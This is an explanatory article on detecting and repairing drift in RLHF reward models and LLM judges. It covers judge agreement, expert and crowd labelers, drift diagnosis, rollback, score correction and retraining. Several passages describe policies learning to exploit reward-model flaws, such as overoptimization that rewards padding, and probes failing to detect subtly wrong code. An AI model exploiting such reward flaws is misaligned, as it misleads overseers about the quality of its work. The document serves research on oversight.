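An agreement rate can't distinguish differences in preference from mistakes. Suppose 60% of people want concise answers and 40% want detailed ones. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. They would also agree 52% of the time if everyone wanted concise answers but carelessly picked the detailed one 40% of the time. Having each person judge the same items twice can distinguish these cases, because people with a real preference will nearly always repeat their choice, while careless ones will do so only 52% of the time.

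If 40% of judges choose a detailed answer over a concise one, the majority label favors the concise answer. This removes errors if the 40% were careless, but hides their preference if they want more detail. In the second case, a reward model trained on the majority labels could match them on every pair and still choose the less suitable answer for two users in five.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested how well reward models handle individual preferences. They took questions from 2,830 users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. An LLM wrote one response that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated both from 1 to 5. On following the user's list, the responses written to follow it averaged about 4.9 and those written to avoid it about 1.5. The responses that avoided the list still scored between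 4.3 and 4.7 on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the response that suited the user 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so they should have scored about 50% if the two responses had differed only in personal fit. The higher scores probably reflect overlap between what individual users want and what most people like. The unsuitable responses were also rated about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on general quality, so the pairs didn't completely isolate personal taste.

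Giving reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn each history into a list of likely criteria, which brought accuracy back to its original level and often above it. Human judges may need similar help, because those who don't know what the user wanted tend to rely on their own taste.

Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark predicts how well reward models work for best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two other personalized benchmarks, but they covered only six reward models. With so few, a correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. An LLM judge supplied the final scores.

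### Remedies for judge error

Experts help when crowd workers miss something that training would teach them to notice. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowd workers on replies to people describing personal troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowd workers rated each reply, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees.

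Experts don't always agree, though. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies their disagreement rather than treating it as noise to remove. Experts are also expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that a company that relies on them needs a way to assess them.

**More time** has less direct support because Wen and colleagues didn't test it. In their reading task, people without a time limit had established the correct answers, so careful readers could find the errors. But more time helps little if judges can't see the evidence. The human evaluators behind the task-specific reward model also had no time limit, but according to Chandna and colleagues, they couldn't read the whole story.

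A developer can have experts review a small part of the sample slowly, with full access to sources, and use their verdicts to measure the ordinary judges' false positive rate. Detecting a rise from 30% to 48%, as in the programming task, would take about 110 wrong outputs from each version of the policy. If half the outputs are wrong, the experts would have to review about 220 per version, or 440 in total. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 147 hours.

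**Items with known answers** can identify careless judges. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 crowd workers each completed nine comparisons, including two "golden questions" with known answers. Those who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven. Golden questions that looked like ordinary comparisons were better at distinguishing good annotators from bad ones than those with explicit instructions about what to choose. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the study is weak evidence about performance on subtle errors. With only two golden questions, someone guessing between two options would get both right a quarter of the time.

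Such tests can also show that a task is unsuitable for crowd workers. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a study that screened participants, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and visible. Only 24% passed. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgments.

Known-answer items can also go out of date. In the project by Ziegler and colleagues, the labeling company took its test items from the original model. As training changed the policy's outputs, labelers could tell the test items from the real ones. New items should therefore come from the current policy and include errors that earlier judges missed.

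Judges who didn't supply the training labels can reveal habits peculiar to the people who did. In the summarization project, the researchers recognized the copying that their labelers had rewarded. But new judges may have the same weaknesses. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena users, while the judges came from a freelancing site. The judges approved 47% of the wrong answers before training and 70% after.

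AI assistance could help judges by finding relevant passages, writing tests or criticizing an answer. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such methods hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Their own programming judges could run any test they wrote and still made mistakes. In "Real-World Summarization", two LLMs passed the attention check that most crowd workers failed, but LLMs were less reliable on subtler errors. An assistant may also share the reward model's mistakes.

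Examining the policy's internal activations hasn't solved the problem either. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to detect incorrect programs. Their probe was not much better than guessing on the policy trained with the two easiest tests, although a similar probe had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

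**Reporting the spread of views** helps when judges legitimately disagree. "Why Expert Alignment Is Hard" cites research showing that majority votes on subjective language tasks can erase important differences between annotators. A developer can keep every judge's verdict and report results for groups with different needs. For example, a policy might win 60% of comparisons overall because it wins 75% among the two thirds of judges who want short answers and 30% among the rest. That may be a reason to offer two styles of answer. Reporting the spread won't help with the invented quotations in the first example, because all the judges there preferred the same wrong answer.

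## What to do when a check fails

A failed check shows that the reward model and people disagree more than they should, but it doesn't show why, and the right repair depends on the cause. For example, rolling back the policy won't help if the labelers have started to apply a new rule, and buying new labels wastes money if a provider has replaced the LLM judge without notice.

### Finding the cause

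The pattern of disagreement usually points to one of the four sources of drift.

| Pattern | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs get different scores than before | The reward model, LLM judge or its prompt changed | Restore the old version |
| People reverse earlier verdicts on the fixed pairs | The judges or their standard changed | Retrain the judges, or relabel if the new standard is intended |
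| The disputed outputs share a feature, such as padding, and score highly | The policy changed | Stop training or roll back |
| Disagreements cluster in a new subject or language, even with the earlier policy | The prompts changed | Collect comparisons on the new prompts |

The first test is to rescore the same outputs and compare the results with the earlier scores, which requires no new human labels. A frozen reward model returns the same scores for the same outputs, so any difference means that something in the scoring has changed. An LLM judge's scores may vary between runs, which makes a real change harder to detect.

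*Who Drifted* proposes a way to monitor such judges. People label a fixed set of outputs once, and the current judge regularly re-scores them while scoring new outputs. One alarm tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the fixed set, and another tracks falling scores on new outputs. The fixed outputs stay the same even if the system gets worse, so the method attributes the problem to the judge if the fixed-set alarm goes off before the new-output alarm or shortly after it. If only the new-output alarm goes off, the method attributes the problem to the system.

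In tests, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs where the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 runs where the judge was given a stricter scoring prompt. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. But if the judge and the policy change together, the method identifies only the judge, so the developer should check the policy again after fixing the judge. The method also can't detect a new human standard, because the human labels never change.

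Netflix uses an LLM judge to check short texts that explain why it recommends a title. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) treat a sustained fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the generator has got worse. A stricter judge would also pass fewer drafts, so this inference is safe only if the judge's scores on fixed outputs haven't changed.

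If both the policy and the prompts have changed, the developer can measure agreement for all four combinations of old and new. Suppose agreement is 70% for the earlier policy on old prompts and 60% for the current policy on new ones. If it is 69% for the earlier policy on new prompts and 61% for the current policy on old ones, the change in policy explains nearly all of the fall. The regular checks already supply the first two figures, and the other two take about 350 more comparisons each.

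Reading the pairs on which people disagreed with the reward model is faster. A developer can take the 30 on which the model was most confident and look for something its preferred answers have in common.

### Stopping or rolling back

Stopping a training run has little downside and prevents further damage while people look for the cause. If the system is already deployed, the developer can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

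The safest checkpoint to restore is the last one that passed a human check, even if a later one has a higher reward. If the developer saved 15 checkpoints between that one and the one that failed, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range would find where the decline began in four human checks. This assumes that quality doesn't recover after it falls, and a noisy result can send the search in the wrong direction.

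Rolling back to an older policy doesn't repair the reward model. If the developer trains that policy against the same reward model again, the policy will probably learn to exploit the same flaw. The older policy may also do no better than the current one on prompts that users have only recently started to send.

Continuing to train a damaged policy can be worse than restarting from the original model, even with a better reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labeling, reward-model training and policy optimization, using a larger reward model instead of human labelers. Policies that restarted from the original model each round were the most robust. Those that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, because their outputs had become less varied, which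 left little room for further learning. Starting from a blend of earlier policies' weights helped on average but didn't rescue the worst runs. The policies had only 410 million parameters, so larger ones may recover more easily.

### Correcting scores without new labels

If a reward model overrates one policy's answers by a fairly constant amount, the developer can subtract that amount. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, estimate it from votes that people have already cast on Chatbot Arena. The site gives each policy an Elo score, from which the expected win rate of an overrated policy O against a reference policy R is

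P(O beats R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

If policy O is 50 points behind policy R, it should win about 43% of the time. The team has both policies answer 20,000 prompts and calculates the win rate that the reward model predicts for O. They then find one number, Δ, to add to all of O's scores so that the predicted win rate matches the expected one. If Δ is −2, the preferred answer changes in a pair where O's score was 1.5 higher than R's, but not in one where it was 3 higher. Finally, they fine-tune the reward model on the corrected preferences.

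One test of this correction used five reward models, a Gemma 2 policy that the models overrated, and GPT-4o mini as the reference. The most biased reward model's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning it on the uncorrected preferences gave only 70.0%, so most of the gain came from the correction. The least biased model's accuracy fell slightly, from 66.3% to 66.0%. A developer should therefore measure the bias before correcting it.

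A single offset penalizes everything the overrated policy does, good or bad. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often afterwards, which may be an overcorrection. Using a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt raised RM-Bench accuracy by another 0.9 points. But adding the same number to all of a policy's scores for a prompt doesn't change their order, so best-of-n selection improves only if the fine-tuning teaches the reward model something more general. The method also needs human votes on the policy, which don't exist for a policy still in training.

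The reweighting method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also needs no new labels. The weight of an old comparison between outputs A and B is

w = [π(A) / π₀(A)] × [π(B) / π₀(B)],

where π is the current policy's probability of producing an output and π₀ is that of the policy that originally produced it. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times.

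A few comparisons with large weights can easily dominate the rest. If 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the full set provides about as much information as 39 equally weighted comparisons. In the language-model experiments, the researchers therefore flattened the weights, partly by raising them to the power of 0.001. That alone turns a weight of one million into about 1.01, so the correction was very small. This fits the earlier finding that much of the improvement came from changing the KL penalty.

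Reweighting requires the original policy's probability for every labeled output, which a developer may not have for data from other sources. It also can't supply human judgments about kinds of answers that nobody has labeled.

### Revising an LLM judge's prompt

A developer can change an LLM judge's instructions without training it. Kleinkop and colleagues tested five automatic ways to do this:

- GEPA has a language model study the judge's past results and propose new prompts. It keeps several candidates that do well on different cases.
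- SIMBA adds rules or examples based on past cases.
- Rubric Synthesis rewrites only the scoring rubric. A stronger language model drafts twelve versions, and the system keeps the best of those and the current one.
- The other two methods change only the human-rated examples in the prompt. One, simulated annealing, adds, removes or replaces one example at a time. The other, TPE, uses a statistical model to predict which sets of examples will work well.

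The experiment used a benchmark of 600 German–English shop conversations with human ratings from 1 to 5. Each test stream had 500 conversation turns, and the system received the average human rating after every turn. The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and a compressed version of Gemma 4. Prompt updates were scheduled after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, and the mix of conversations changed abruptly after turn 214.

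The table shows the judges' average error in rating points for one of the three kinds of stream. Each figure is the median of three streams.

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next update | After the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GPT, SIMBA then Rubric Synthesis | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
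| Gemma, SIMBA | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemma, TPE | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In all three kinds of stream, the six configurations tested with each judge ended with a lower typical error than the original prompt, but most didn't fully regain the advantage they had before the shift.

An update can also increase the error. On another kind of stream, the error for Rubric Synthesis with the GPT judge rose from 0.36 before the shift to 1.10 just after it. After the next update it reached 1.33, more than twice the error of the original prompt. This may be because the system, by default, compared candidate prompts on cases from the previous update period. Those cases, turns 96 to 163, all came before the shift. The last update could use turns 164 to 265, half of which came after the shift, and the error fell to 0.44. A developer should therefore choose a new prompt using cases from after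 the change.

Using more tokens didn't reliably help. In an initial comparison without a shift, a medium-sized version of SIMBA with the Gemma judge used about 18.7 million tokens and had an average error of 0.50. A larger version used 26.3 million tokens and did no better. Only two configurations, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, were among the best trade-offs between token use and error with both judges, but Rubric Synthesis was also among the methods most vulnerable to the shift.

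The team also tried updating the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6. They tested this with Rubric Synthesis and GEPA, on one kind of stream and only with the GPT judge. The most responsive setting, 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4, worked best. With Rubric Synthesis, it lowered the error over the whole stream from 0.53 under the fixed schedule to 0.47, while the least responsive setting raised it to 0.56. With GEPA, the most responsive setting lowered the error from 0.59 to 0.49, although the paper elsewhere gives 0.55 for what appears to be the same fixed-schedule setup.

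These results don't separate the effect of better timing from that of more frequent updates. The judges' error was often close to 0.4 even before the shift, so the most responsive setting could trigger updates when nothing had changed. It allowed up to 25 updates, compared with six on the schedule.

Real feedback is much slower and less complete. If people rate one conversation in 100, collecting 20 ratings takes 2,000 conversations, and the judge may have been wrong for most of them. Ratings may also arrive late, or raters may disagree. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show the system is ready for production.

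A judge can match human verdicts and still reject an output for the wrong reason. At Netflix, the generator uses the judge's reason to revise a rejected text, so a wrong reason leads to a bad revision. Kong and colleagues therefore tune each rubric on human explanations as well as pass-or-fail labels. On one of three criteria, tuning on labels alone didn't improve the original rubric, but adding the explanations made the judge better at catching bad texts. The team collects about 300 new human ratings a week during tests and requires human review of a re-tuned rubric. The tuning comparison started from the original rubrics, so it doesn't show how well the method repairs a judge that has drifted.

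### Retraining on fresh comparisons

If a reward model misjudges a kind of output that was missing from its training data, the most direct repair is to have people label such outputs and retrain it. Bai and colleagues did this in a weekly cycle in 2022. They had crowdworkers compare replies from the best policy they could train, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on the combined data. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

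One experiment tested whether newer data helped by training two policies with the same settings and the same total amount of data. The first used about 44,000 early comparisons. The second used an equal mixture of early comparisons, best-of-n comparisons and comparisons from recently trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

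Meta followed a similar pattern with its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches, gathering new ones from the latest models before each round of tuning. The company warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without new comparisons. But when Meta trained the third version of the chat model only on selected outputs from the second, the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Including the best outputs from all earlier versions fixed this kind of problem.

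Keeping old data also helped in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, where reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds led to better policies than those trained only on the latest round. The larger amount of data probably explains part of the improvement, since a mixture of old and new comparisons of the same size as one round did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

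Retraining can't correct a mistake that the labelers share, because the fresh comparisons will contain it too.

### Testing the repair

Developers should test a repaired reward model on labels they didn't use to repair it. Suppose a developer tries 20 new judge prompts on 200 human-labeled pairs, and every prompt would agree with people 70% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, chance alone will make the best one look about 76% accurate. The developer would report a 6-point gain from a change that did nothing. A reward model trained directly on the 200 pairs could look even better by fitting random errors in their labels.

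A safer approach is to divide the labels into three parts before starting: one to make the repair, one to choose between candidate repairs, and one to test the final choice. Kong and colleagues split their data this way. All pairs from the same prompt should go into the same part, or the test will be too easy. Meta kept 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. A developer who uses the results of a failed test to design the next repair needs a new test set, because the old one has become repair data. Ideally, the labels for the final test should come from people who did not label the other parts.

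Passing this test shows only that the repaired reward model works on outputs that already exist. Optimizing a policy against it will again favor any outputs it still overrates. For example, a reward model that no longer overrates padding may still overrate apologies, which few of the test outputs contained. In all four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the retrained reward model's scores again diverged from the true scores as the policy moved far from its starting point.

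A repaired reward model therefore needs a second human check, using outputs from the newly optimized policy.

### Withholding the release

Withholding a release can be the most disruptive response, since users have to wait and the developer may have to repeat the training. It makes sense if the new policy fails the second check, or if nobody can explain the original failure and the possible harm is serious. Withholding the release doesn't fix the problem by itself, and the version already in use may have the same problem.

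Sometimes a developer can withhold only part of a release. If agreement has fallen only for legal questions, the old version can keep answering those, as long as it still passes a check on them, while the new version handles the rest. Netflix withholds individual texts. When the judge rejects a text, the generator gets up to three attempts to revise it, and the system drops the text if it still fails. This limits the damage from a bad generator, but the judge's approval doesn't justify releasing a text if the human check has shown that the judge is unreliable.
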